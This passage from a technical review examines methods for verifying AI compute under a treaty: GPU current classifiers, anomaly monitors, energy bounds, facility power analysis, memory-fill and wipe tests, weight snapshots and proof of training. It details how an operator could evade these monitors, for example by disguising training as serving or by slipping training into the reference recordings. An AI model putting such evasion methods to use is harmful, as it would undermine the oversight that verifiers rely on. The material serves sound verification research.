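| Slowing the chip | 74–92% | 100% |
| Mixing full fine-tuning with serving | 80–100% | 99–100% |
| Mixing LoRA with serving | 30–74% | 48–88% |
| Mixing LoRA with serving, with an added rule | 90–100% | 98–100% |

In the recordings that mixed LoRA with serving, the update took up only about 1 percent of the time, so it barely affected features calculated over the full five seconds. The added rule looks for the update directly, by measuring the deepest dip in the current:

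depth of dip = 1 − (lowest 20-millisecond average ÷ median current)

If the dip is deep enough and consists mainly of low frequencies, the rule relabels the recording as training. The frequency condition excludes dips caused by an idle chip. Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth so that the rule caused no extra false alarms in their ordinary recordings, but it did cause some in recordings they had not used to set the depth.

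The disguises reduced training speed by 28 to 69 percent compared with ordinary full fine-tuning, so the same training would take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

The experiment leaves out some conditions of a large data centre. The serving recordings covered only prompt processing, not token generation. Every training recording contained a complete optimizer update, and all the work ran on one chip. In a large run that shards its optimizer data, each chip updates only a fraction of the parameters. If 64 chips shared a 70-billion-parameter model, each chip's update would take about 6 milliseconds, which the rule's 20-millisecond average would partly smooth out. The chips would also pause to exchange data, and those pauses might be an equally good sign of training, but a test on one chip can't show that.

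### Looking for undeclared work

A classifier needs examples of training, including any disguises the verifier expects. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested an alternative in which the verifier records the operator's permitted work and looks for anything that differs from it. Scher and Thiergart suggested this in 2024, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tried it with measurements from outside the chip.

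Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current on one H200. The declared work was generating tokens, processing prompts, and leaving the chip idle. Kimpson trained an isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data, only on recordings of this work. The forest repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high anomaly score to any recording isolated after only a few splits. Kimpson used separate recordings of declared work to set a threshold that 5 percent of their five-second windows would exceed. The monitor raises an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold.

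On the test day, Kimpson hid training in short episodes between periods of declared serving. The monitor detected all 188 episodes that the recordings captured in full, which lasted from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. The median delay was 3.0 seconds, excluding 47 episodes that began while the monitor was still in alarm, usually just after another episode had ended. Kimpson counted those 47 as detected.

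The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but 28 minutes of that time, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on a busy server. It raised no false alarms during the 28 minutes of serving, but the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 an hour per chip (the upper 95 percent bound). At that rate, a site with 1,000 busy chips would have 6,300 false alarms an hour.

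An alarm from this monitor means the work is undeclared, but the work may not be training. Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all received similar scores. The monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time when the chip ran undeclared non-AI jobs. It also flagged a job that went through every step of training but discarded the updates to the model. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which inspectors have to investigate but may have an innocent explanation. The monitor could work well under a treaty that requires operators to declare every job, but it would be a poor fit for a public cloud, where tenants are free to run whatever they like.

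The method depends on the reference, the set of recordings that show what declared work looks like. If the reference leaves out a permitted job, the monitor may raise constant false alarms, which are inconvenient but which the verifier would notice. Kimpson's monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle when the reference omitted idle recordings.

Other faults in the reference can go unnoticed. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the threshold but left them out of the examples the forest learned from, idle time looked so unusual that the threshold rose above the scores for training. The monitor then missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms. An operator could cause a similar failure by secretly training while the verifier makes the recordings. Adding 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of threshold recordings stopped the monitor from detecting the best-hidden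 run. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and make sure the chip does only the declared work.

The verifier also has to test the monitor by running known training jobs. A working monitor flagged all of Kimpson's openly run training, while the one with the idle fault flagged only 0.17 percent of it. But a monitor can catch open training and miss hidden training. After the 90 seconds of training had raised the threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99 percent of open training while missing the best-hidden run. The test jobs should therefore include training mixed with serving, which looks more like declared work.

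Reference recordings also have to cover several days. Checks against a short recording from one day flagged 29 percent of the same declared serving work on other days.

Every AI job in the experiment used a model with 168 million parameters. At 16 bytes per parameter, training such a model takes about 2.7 GB before activations, or 2 percent of the memory on an H200. A real operator might serve dozens of much larger models across thousands of chips, and the reference would have to include every model. Kimpson did not test how the method performs as the reference grows. The experiment also left out LoRA mixed with serving, the hardest disguise to detect in the two earlier studies, and assumed that the operator did not adapt to the monitor. The results are promising for a small set of fixed jobs on one chip, but it's too early to assume they would carry over to a data centre.

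### How much hidden work a power meter can miss

Every operation uses energy, so a power meter must put some limit on how much work a chip has done. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how tight that limit is, assuming that the meter is accurate and that the declared work really ran. The meter measures total energy:

E = r_d × C_d + r_h × C_h + E₀

Here C_d and C_h are the numbers of declared and hidden operations, r_d and r_h are the energy costs per operation, and E₀ is the energy the chip uses for everything else. The verifier knows C_d, but only a range for r_d and E₀. An honest job might fall at the top of both ranges, so the verifier has to accept any total up to that level. An operator who does the declared work at the lowest cost can spend the difference on hidden work:

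maximum C_h = [(highest r_d − lowest r_d) × C_d + (highest E₀ − lowest E₀)] ÷ lowest r_h

Hidden work also has to fit into the time that declared work leaves free.

The ranges were wide. On NVIDIA A100s, an operation in a 16-bit format used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Most of the variation came from the numbers in the calculation, since multiplying zeros switches fewer transistors. Hidden work in an 8-bit format could use as little as 0.51 picojoules per operation. The chip's power use for everything else varied by 41 watts, including an allowance for measurement error.

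With these figures, the meter could miss hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity, meaning the number of 16-bit operations it could perform running at full speed throughout. The result can exceed 1 because the chip is twice as fast in the 8-bit format. This worst case assumes that everything favours the cheater at once, and perhaps no actual job could reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues also constructed honest and cheating runs that used the same total energy, and the cheating runs hid work equal to up to 0.41 times the chip's capacity.

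A verifier with more information can reduce the worst case. Each row of the table keeps the conditions in the rows above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The declared work used its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from rerunning it | 0.34 |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those in the AI model layers tested | 0.071 |
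| The chip's other energy use is that of a chip already at work | 0.059 |

The lower figures depend on conditions that are hard to meet. Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the operator's chip during the original run, because speed and voltage affect how much energy the work uses. No deployable method can establish that clock speed today, and without it the worst case stays at about 1. The third row depends on an assumption about the cheater that the verifier cannot check.

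Even the lowest figure, 0.059, would leave room for a lot of hidden work at a large site. Kimpson and colleagues measured individual chips and offer no bound for a whole facility. But if that figure applied to each of 10,000 A100s, hidden work could reach 5.8 × 10^24 operations in a year, nearly six times the limit in the draft treaty. They also took their energy readings from the chip's own sensor. An outside meter would include cooling and power supply losses, which would make the bound looser.

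### Detecting training from a data centre's power supply

It may be easier to detect that a site is training than to set an upper limit on how much work it has hidden. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) studied detection using simulated readings from a power meter covering a whole facility. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate in sync and then all exchange gradients. In the simulation, power drops by about 30 percent during the exchange, and the cycle repeats roughly once a second.

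The timing drifts as chips slow down or heat up, so a search for one fixed frequency can fail. The researchers adapted a method from sonar that follows a changing frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for a path through the frames that stays on strong frequencies without jumping around:

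score = [sum of strengths along the path − penalty × sum of jumps in frequency] ÷ number of frames

With the threshold set for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, this method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings. A simpler search for a fixed frequency detected 98 percent when the timing was steady and 59 percent when it drifted slightly. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33 percent.

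The researchers tested eight ways for an operator to disguise the cycle. Only large variations in the amount of work per training step hid many runs, and the strongest version escaped detection in 73 percent of five-minute windows. Combining evidence from successive windows caught 87 percent of the best-disguised runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1 percent per run. For each window, the researchers calculated p, the probability that a site without the hidden run would score at least as high. They multiplied together the values of 1 ÷ (2√p) and raised an alarm when the product passed 1,000.

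The remaining 13 percent escaped detection, but in a test with a 30-million-parameter model, disguised training took 93 percent more computation to reach the same result. At that rate, a 90-day run would take 174 days on the same chips. Another version of the disguise required 267 percent more computation, and the monitor detected every such run within six hours. Nobody has measured the extra computation required for a large model.

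The detection rates come entirely from simulation. The training part of the simulation uses published measurements of real systems, but the researchers built the serving part themselves and have not compared it with recordings from a data centre. In the main test, the hidden run used 90 percent of the site's AI power. The method still worked when they reduced this to 20 percent, but a run on 1,000 chips at a site with 10,000 would be a smaller share than any they tested.

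Some permitted work could also cause alarms. Servers that process prompts in regular batches may have a similar cycle, and the chips' own power controls may too. If the rules allow small training runs, the meter may also detect those, and it can't measure their size. Large batteries could hide the cycle by smoothing the site's power use, and an operator might install them for ordinary reasons, since grid operators want steadier demand. The verifier would then have to put a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries.

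None of these instruments measures how much memory is in use. Memory chips need power to retain data, but they draw it whether or not a program has allocated the space. An outside meter can therefore expose a false claim that an AI chip is idle, but probably not a false claim that half its memory is empty.

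## Testing whether memory is free or already in use

If an operator says that part of a chip's memory is empty, a verifier can check by filling it. The verifier has the chip store a large block of random data, then asks questions about the block at unpredictable times. Random data can't be compressed, so a 60 GB block takes up 60 GB. If the answers are correct and arrive quickly enough, the block must be in the chip's HBM, and nothing else can be using that space.

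This test is appealing because it doesn't rely on the chip's own counters or the operator's software. It is secure only if the time limit is too short for the chip to fetch the data from somewhere slower or recalculate it.

### Proofs of secure erasure

The idea comes from research on small devices such as sensors. In 2010, Daniele Perito and Gene Tsudik proposed "proofs of secure erasure" to remove malware from devices with no special security hardware. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's whole memory, and the device proves that it has stored all of the data. A device that passes has no room left for malware, so the verifier can install clean software.

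Sending the data takes a long time when the memory is large. *Notes on software based compute usage verification*, which applies the idea to AI chips, assumes that a verifier could send an H100 about 0.1 GB per second, so filling its 80 GB would take more than 13 minutes. Many later designs send only a short seed, from which the device generates the data. Generating the data must be slow, or the device could store just the seed and recreate any piece on request.

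It is hard to erase a device's memory both quickly and completely. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares several protocols. One of them, DFKP, erases all of the memory and has a formal security proof, but it requires so much computation that it may suit only devices with little memory. Another, KK, is faster but erases only a small fraction of the memory.

### A test on an H100

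In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues tried a test of this kind on an H100, assuming that the verifier trusts neither the server nor the chip. They stored a 60 GB block of random data in HBM. The verifier then sent a batch of fresh nonces at random intervals of up to two minutes.

The chip first combines the whole block with a key that depends on the nonces, so it can't prepare answers in advance. It then runs many copies of Argon2id, a hash function designed to require a lot of memory access. (A hash function turns data into a short code that nobody can predict without doing the calculation.) Where each copy reads next depends on what it has just read, so the chip can't fetch the right data early. The chip combines the results into one short code and returns it, and the verifier checks the code and the time taken.

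If the block is in host memory, the data has to cross the PCIe link to reach the chip, which adds roughly

extra time = data read ÷ speed of the link

In 550 measurements, answers took at least 350 milliseconds longer when the block was in host memory than when it was in HBM, so the two cases were easy to tell apart. The verifier could still tell them apart when it ran the test over a network, and when the chip had recently accessed the block.

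These measurements compare a block entirely in HBM with one entirely outside it. An operator who needed a little space would move only part of the block. An H100's PCIe link carries about 64 GB per second, so moving 1 GB would add about 16 milliseconds. Monfared and colleagues did not measure the smallest missing piece the test could detect.

The block leaves at most 20 GB of an H100's memory free. Smaller models could run beside it, but Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, needs at least 36 GB even at 4 bits per parameter. When this model ran alongside the block, part of the block moved to host memory, and answers to the memory test became visibly slower. To pass the test, the operator would have to keep the block in HBM, which would make the model run much more slowly.

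The test had a negligible effect on power use and serving speed over ten minutes. Monfared and colleagues also tried three kinds of puzzle that measure how busy a chip's processors are: searching for a hash with a particular property, doing a long chain of calculations that must run in order, and multiplying large matrices. Each took longer when a language model was using the same parts of the chip. But these puzzles have to run continuously, so all three used noticeably more power, and the first two also slowed the model.

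### What the test leaves open

The speed measurements don't capture the main burden on an honest operator, which is losing use of the memory. When eight H100s serve a 70-billion-parameter model, the weights take 17.5 GB per chip, so a 60 GB block would leave at most 2.5 GB per chip for everything else. That is enough for about 60,000 tokens of key-value cache across the server, compared with up to 1.3 million at vLLM's default setting. No commercial service would accept such a reduction. A smaller block would take less memory from the operator but leave more room for hidden work.

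Even 20 GB of free memory per chip adds up to a lot across many chips. Training a 70-billion-parameter model sharded across 64 chips takes about 17.5 GB on each, not counting activations. To leave too little memory for undeclared training, the verifier would have to fill almost all the memory that declared work doesn't use.

All the models that competed with the block were serving, not training. The test cannot tell the two apart, because a slow answer shows only that something else is occupying the memory. Monfared and colleagues also don't specify how slow an answer must be for the verifier to raise an alarm, or report rates of false alarms or missed violations. They describe their results as signs that memory is in use, not as proof.

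Another weakness is that a different chip might answer. Monfared and colleagues suggest checking for the tiny rounding differences that distinguish one chip model from another. This could rule out an answer from a different model, but not from another H100. They consider that acceptable, but it is a problem for a verifier who wants to know whether a particular chip's memory is free, because an idle chip could answer for a busy one.

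Timing might solve this if the verifier could measure it precisely enough. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that a server typically reads its own main memory in about 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) but takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds to fetch data from another server. Keeping ordinary variation in network timing to tens or low hundreds of nanoseconds requires carefully tuned software and a measuring device right beside the server. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a network timing test can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

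The verifier can instead fill every chip at the same time, so that none has room to hold another's data. It also has to fill host memory and disks, or the operator could move data there. The research note on software-based verification describes a version for idle machines that fills 99 percent of memory. The verifier repeatedly sends a short random number, and the chip has to combine it with all the stored data to produce a single bit. The verifier raises an alarm if the bit is wrong or takes more than twice as long as it should.

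The note describes this test as untried and says it might not work on an H100. A disk can send the chip about 10 GB per second, so if an honest answer takes one second, the operator could reload a substantial part of the missing data in that time. The server's main processor could also do some of the calculation. The note suggests replacing that calculation with matrix multiplication, which AI chips do much faster than ordinary processors.

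### Memory accounting

A verifier can't fill a busy server's memory with random data, because the model and its users need that memory. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, a forum post about checking that chips are only serving models, describes another approach. The operator declares its model, and the verifier records the data entering and leaving each server. The verifier then reruns a sample of requests to confirm that the declared model produced the outputs, and measures how much memory and chip time the requests use. It uses these measurements to estimate how much memory and chip time all the declared work needs, and compares that with what the servers have.

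For memory, the comparison is

unexplained memory = total memory − weights − cache − working space

Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory. If they serve the 70-billion-parameter model with a million tokens in the cache, the weights take up 140 GB and the cache 328 GB. That leaves 172 GB, or 27 percent of the total, for working space and anything hidden. With 100,000 tokens in the cache late at night, 467 GB is unaccounted for, even though the operator has done nothing wrong. The verifier could ask the operator to shrink the reserved cache at quiet times and fill the difference with random data, so that the two methods together cover the memory.

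The forum post's suggested target for this kind of check is to account for more than 95 percent of computation, on the assumption that an operator might have about 5 percent of its computing power in secret data centres anyway. Accounting for 95 percent of memory would not establish this, because a hidden job that fits into the remaining 5 percent can use much more than 5 percent of a chip's arithmetic capacity. The verifier therefore has to account for chip time as well.

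Memory has one advantage over power because a model's weights take up the same space at any clock speed. Kimpson and colleagues found that power measurements give only a loose upper limit on hidden work unless the verifier knows the chip's clock speed. The cache is harder to estimate than the weights because its size depends on which requests were in progress at the same time, so the verifier also needs accurate start and finish times.

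The reruns must match the original outputs closely, or an operator could blame small rounding differences for outputs that came from a different model. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya argues that exact matches are possible without slowing the service if the operator records the chip type, the weights, the software versions, how the model was split across chips, and how many requests the chip processed together. Only the last changes while the server is running, and it is a single number.

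The record of requests also has to be complete. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes hashing all data that enters or leaves a data centre. The verifier receives only the hashes, so the operator's data stays private. If the operator later changes the record, it will no longer match the hashes.

When the forum post first appeared, its author knew of no demonstration that met the 95 percent standard. A later edit described memory accounting and reruns as probably workable and predicted prototypes of some of the proposed measures within months.

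### Memory wipes

Accounting may leave a small part of memory unexplained, and a hidden model could stay there for months. A memory wipe is meant to remove any such model. The operator stops all work, the machine fills its memory with random data, and the verifier checks randomly chosen locations. The operator then reloads a model from an approved list. *AI 2040*, an AI Futures Project scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, includes wipes among its verification measures.

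The wipe has to be nearly complete. The forum post takes the example of a 1 GB model in a rack of 100 chips with 192 GB each:

1 ÷ (100 × 192) = 0.000052, or about 0.005 percent

The verifier would therefore have to confirm that the random data fills more than 99.99 percent of memory. This is a strict standard, because a 1 GB model has only about 500 million parameters at 16 bits each. The weights of a 70-billion-parameter model would take up 0.7 percent of the same rack's memory, and everything needed to continue training it would take 5.8 percent.

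Checking for such a small gap is easier than it sounds. If a fraction f of the random data is missing and the verifier checks k locations at random, the chance of missing the gap is

(1 − f)^k

For the 1 GB model, about 57,500 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing piece. At one millisecond each, they would take about a minute.

The calculation counts only HBM, and newer racks have more memory of every kind. NVIDIA increased the HBM per chip from 192 GB on the GB200 to as much as 288 GB on the GB300, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA details Blackwell Ultra GB300*. A 72-chip GB200 rack also has 17 terabytes of host memory, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #B200*. *Memory Wipes*, an account of experiments by the engineering company Amodo Design, puts the data needed to fill a whole rack, including its disks, at 500 terabytes.

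| Memory the verifier checks | Total | Share taken by a 1 GB model | Checks for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 chips with 192 GB each | 19.2 TB | 0.0052% | 57,500 |
| 100 chips with 288 GB each | 28.8 TB | 0.0035% | 86,300 |
| GB200 rack, HBM and host memory | 30.8 TB | 0.0032% | 92,300 |
| Whole rack, including disks | 500 TB | 0.0002% | 1.5 million |

Even 1.5 million checks would take only 25 minutes at one millisecond each. Filling the memory in the first place is the slow part.

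### A prototype

Amodo Design built a working version on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. It wiped more than 1,900 MB of the computer's 2 GB of memory, plus an attached solid-state drive. The company then timed the method on a server with NVIDIA H200s and used the results to estimate how long larger machines would take.

The verifier sends a seed, and the machine uses it to calculate a label for each memory location. Each label is a hash of its own position and several earlier labels:

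label(n) = H(n, labels of its parents)

To recreate a deleted label, the machine would first have to recreate the labels it depends on. The software keeps only labels that would take many steps to rebuild. The server's main processor could calculate about 40,900 hashes within the one-millisecond time limit, so the design uses labels that need at least 65,536 hashes to rebuild.

The drawback is that the machine has to calculate far more labels than it keeps. In Amodo Design's first version, filling 130 GiB required calculating about 2,000 times as many labels as would fit, which would have taken 61 hours. Splitting the memory into smaller sections, each with its own chain of labels, cut the time sharply. The company now estimates 43 minutes for one GB200 compute tray, which holds a few of the rack's chips and their host memory.

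That figure doesn't include disks. Amodo Design tested a 1 TB drive advertised to write at 4,000 MB per second, but its speed dropped to between 70 and 180 MiB per second after about 12 GiB. Filling the drive took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would need more than 24 hours. Writing to several drives at once might help, and so might keeping the disks outside the trays, so that the chips could be wiped without wiping the disks.

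A 43-minute wipe once a day would take a tray out of service for 3 percent of the time, plus the time needed to reload its model. A 24-hour wipe about once a month would take up a similar share. Some operators might accept this under a treaty. But according to the forum post, wipes alone would slow training substantially only if they happened every few minutes, which is far beyond what the prototype can do. Amodo Design expects verifiers to combine wipes with network monitoring and reruns of declared work. Without network controls, an operator could copy a hidden model elsewhere before a wipe and bring it back afterwards.

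Some memory also has to hold the operating system and drivers during the wipe. Amodo Design expects to keep this below 1 GiB. If that figure is for one tray, the 18 trays in a GB200 rack would have up to 18 GiB of unwiped memory in total, well above the forum post's limit of 1 GB per rack. The company has also not yet worked out how to wipe the memory in the network switches.

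## Saving memory contents to check a declared run

Filling a chip's memory can show how much of it is free, but not what the rest contains. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed examining the contents instead. A model's weights result from all its earlier training, so a snapshot of the weights on a chip at a random moment is evidence of which run the chip was working on. The operator then has to supply a training record that leads to those weights. Failing to do so would count against the operator, and a genuine record would let the verifier check whether the run broke any rules.

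### Recording the weights

In Shavit's design, the chip's firmware pauses the chip at random moments and copies the weights in HBM to storage that the operator controls. It also calculates a hash of them:

h = H(w)

Here w is the set of weights on that chip, which in a large run is only a piece of the model. The hash is tiny compared with w. The firmware either keeps the hash in storage on the chip that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server the verifier trusts. If the verifier later asks for w, the operator cannot substitute different weights, because their hash would not match. The timing of the snapshots has to be unpredictable, or the operator could load harmless weights just before each one.

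A snapshot proves only that the chip held certain numbers at a certain time. This is nearly enough to check a chip that serves a model, because every snapshot should match the declared model. In a training run, however, the weights change between snapshots.

The firmware must be able to locate the weights, which different programs store in different places. Shavit suggests recording the program's code along with the memory region declared for the weights, so that the verifier can later check the declaration. A stricter option is to let the chip run only code that the verifier's server has checked and signed. Some legitimate training methods would still complicate the check. With LoRA, the large frozen matrices match the original model exactly, so the snapshot must include the small added matrices. If the software keeps the weights in host memory and sends them to the chip one layer at a time,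 a snapshot of HBM may contain only one layer.

Pausing one chip can hold up every other chip in the run. Shavit's example rate is one snapshot per chip every ten days, or 1,000 pauses a day for a run on 10,000 chips. Copying all 80 GB of an H100's memory over its PCIe link takes about 1.25 seconds, so the run would lose up to 21 minutes a day, or 1.4 percent. If each chip copied only 2 GB of weights, the run would lose about half a minute a day.

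A harder problem is that the same chips also do climate modelling and other work that has no weights to record. Shavit knew of no straightforward way to tell such work from training, and concluded that some chips would have to be exempt for now, which would leave them outside the scheme's guarantee. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could help, since its first stage separates AI work from other work, but its errors would matter more if operators could gain an exemption by fooling it.

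### How many chips to inspect

An operator with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its firmware. Shavit therefore adds physical inspections of randomly chosen chips. Inspectors compare each chip's serial number with a register of chip owners, read the stored hashes, and look for signs of tampering. Operators who don't want inspectors in their buildings could send the servers to a neutral site.

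Inspectors need to find only one chip from a forbidden run, so the calculation is the same as for the random checks in a memory wipe. If the run used a fraction q of the chips and they inspect n at random,

chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If the run used 1 percent of the chips, inspecting 300 at random gives a 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent, chance of including at least one chip from the run. At that share, 300 inspections are enough whether there are 10,000 chips or 10 million. But a run that uses a fixed number of chips is a smaller share of a larger stock, so detecting it takes more inspections.

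This calculation assumes that the register is complete, that the verifier chooses the chips, that tampering leaves traces, and that every chip in the run has kept a snapshot the verifier can link to it. The last assumption fails for short runs. If the firmware takes an average of f snapshots a day at random times, a chip that worked on the run for t days has at least one with probability 1 − e^(−ft). The formula becomes

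chance of finding at least one = 1 − [1 − q(1 − e^(−ft))]^n

The table uses Shavit's rate of 0.1 snapshots a day and 300 inspections after the run has ended.

| Share of chips used | Run of 30 days | Run of 10 days | Run of 3 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 94% | 85% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 25% | 17% | 7% |

Inspectors would need about 3,150 inspections to have a 95 percent chance of detecting a 30-day run on 0.1 percent of the chips. Using more chips for less time would make the run easier to detect. For example, a run on 10 percent of the chips for 3 days is more likely to be detected than one on 1 percent for 30 days, though both use the same amount of chip time. Using fewer chips for longer barely helps the operator, because inspections continue throughout the run. Shavit calculates that making a run up to 100 times longer would lower the chance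 of detection by less than 5 percent.

A snapshot taken before the run reaches the legal limit doesn't prove a violation, since the operator could have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore applies to runs that reach twice the limit. In the earlier example of 1,000 H100s that pass the draft treaty's limit on day 30, only snapshots taken after that day would be incriminating. A verifier who wanted to catch the run sooner could set the inspection rate for a lower limit.

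Shavit's own figures are for a 90 percent chance of detection within 30 days of the end of a run.

| Training run | FLOP | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips | Inspections a year among 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.4 million |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Projected model, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Projected model, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

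The PaLM row is close to the 1 percent example. At the full speed that Shavit assumes, about 990 of the 100,000 H100s could do the training in 30 days. Shavit's formula gives about 245 inspections a month. Raising the chance of detection to 95 percent would take about 320 rather than 300, because some of the chips would have no snapshot. Real runs are slower, so they need more chips and are easier to find.

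Shavit estimates that catching a training run of 10^25 FLOP anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would need 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumes 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The chip count is probably out of date, because Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that NVIDIA alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre GPUs in 2023. Inspections would have to increase roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

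### Matching the weights to a training record

A piece of a model doesn't show how large the run was or what data it used. Shavit would require operators to keep a transcript of every run, containing the settings, the random seed, the training data in order, and regular checkpoints (saved copies of the weights and the optimizer's data). The operator gives the verifier hashes of all this. The verifier then chooses a few segments, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, repeats the next k steps, and checks that

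‖W(i+k) − W′(i+k)‖ < ε

where W(i+k) is the recorded set of weights after those steps, W′(i+k) is the recalculated set, and ε is the largest difference allowed. This comes from proof of learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues designed in 2021 to help developers prove that they own a model. Where a segment ends at a snapshot, the recalculated weights must also be close to the piece that the chip recorded.

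A match shows that the recorded data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next. It doesn't prove that the operator trained the model that way, and researchers soon found ways to fool the original method. Shavit's problem is harder because the operator knows the true history and may be willing to spend more on forging a record than on the training.

An operator could disguise a long run as several short ones, each apparently starting from fresh weights. The verifier can rule this out by requiring every run to start from weights that a known generator produces from a short seed. The verifier could also require operators to submit hashes of their data and settings before training, so that they couldn't design a false record to fit a snapshot taken later. Reinforcement learning remains a serious gap. Shavit sees no obvious way to extend the hash requirement to it, because much of the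 training data doesn't exist until the run is under way.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed another test. Models temporarily fit recent training data unusually well, so a verifier can check whether a checkpoint shows this effect for the data the operator says it just used. Their tests caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research. But a model can fit the declared data well even if the operator added other data, and Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, found that the test does not reliably detect such additions.

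Honest records can also fail the check. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different answer. Over many steps, these differences grow, even between two runs with identical data and settings. A strict limit on the difference would reject honest records, but loosening it would make forgeries harder to detect.

Developers can force the chips to do everything in a fixed order. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, put the resulting slowdown at 1.6 to 8.2 percent for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. The slowdown is much larger when several chips share the arithmetic within a layer, because current deterministic settings lose 64 to 89 percent of the bandwidth between them. Matching results across different chip models is harder still.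 *Optimistic verifiable training by controlling hardware nondeterminism* achieved exact matches on three types of NVIDIA GPU, for models of up to 117 million parameters, by calculating at higher precision and recording how to round the results.

### How later proposals changed the scheme

Scher and Thiergart include weight logging as an option and estimate that it could be ready in one to five years. They think it is worth trying on existing chips, even without strong hardware security. In their version, the chip could store a hash itself or send the full weights to outside storage. In 2026, Ansari still classed proof of training as needing research and development. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, four of eight treaty proposals include cryptographic proof of training and three include rerunning declared work.

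Baker and colleagues would have the chip sign a workload certificate stating that particular code and data produced a particular model, so the verifier would not have to reconstruct the run from scattered snapshots. Limited open-source versions exist, but they don't guarantee that the operator has disclosed every certificate. Baker and colleagues outline a version in which the chip's approved system software would make certificates impossible to skip or delete. The software would still have to recognise weights and data that an operator had disguised.

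A certificate is only as trustworthy as the chip that signs it. Baker and colleagues are sceptical of current chips, noting that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies. Designers often can't fix such flaws after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

An alternative is to rerun parts of the declared work on a trusted cluster, a small facility where the verifier supplies and protects the computers and the operator controls what leaves the building. If the cluster uses the same chips as the operator, a hidden flaw could affect both. To avoid this, the verifier can ask the operator to convert the code for different chips, but simulating the original chips exactly could be around 10,000 times slower.

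Certificates and reruns can confirm that a declared run is genuine, but the operator may have left out another run. Baker and colleagues look for undeclared runs with compute accounting, which compares the declared work with what the chips could have done. Warning signs include declared work that seems unnecessarily slow and chips that use more power than that work requires.

For example, an operator might declare that 1,000 H100s trained a model for 90 days at 30 percent utilisation. At 40 percent, the same job would have taken only 67.5 days. The remaining 22.5 days would be enough for another 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, so the verifier needs a good independent estimate of how fast the job should run. Baker and colleagues accept that this method leaves large margins of error and suits agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared work.

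A secure processor beside the chip could avoid some of this estimation. The guarantee processor in Petrie and Aarne's design could compare the contents of HBM with the declaration during the run, so inspectors would not have to reconstruct events months later. Ansari notes that such a processor could also count operations without double-counting and support a claim that the chips did not do certain kinds of work. Cankaya and colleagues mention a related idea, a small component built into the memory that monitors data moving in and out.

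### Proof of training in 2026

The most complete demonstration is by Liu and Sharma, who wanted to make published AI research easier to check. After every training step, their software multiplies the weights by a fixed set of vectors and adds a hash of the result to a signed record. It also repeats about 1 percent of the steps, chosen at random. The vectors are arranged so that a false update must either change the recorded result or alter many weights, and altering many weights makes the update easier to catch in a repeated step.

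Liu and Sharma tested models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. For the largest, trained on two H100s, the system increased training time by at most 19 percent and memory use by at most 11 percent. If the check relied only on repeating steps, it would have a 1 percent chance of catching a single false step and a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300, as in the sampling of chips. In their tests, the system almost always detected changes to the training data that were large enough to affect the model meaningfully.

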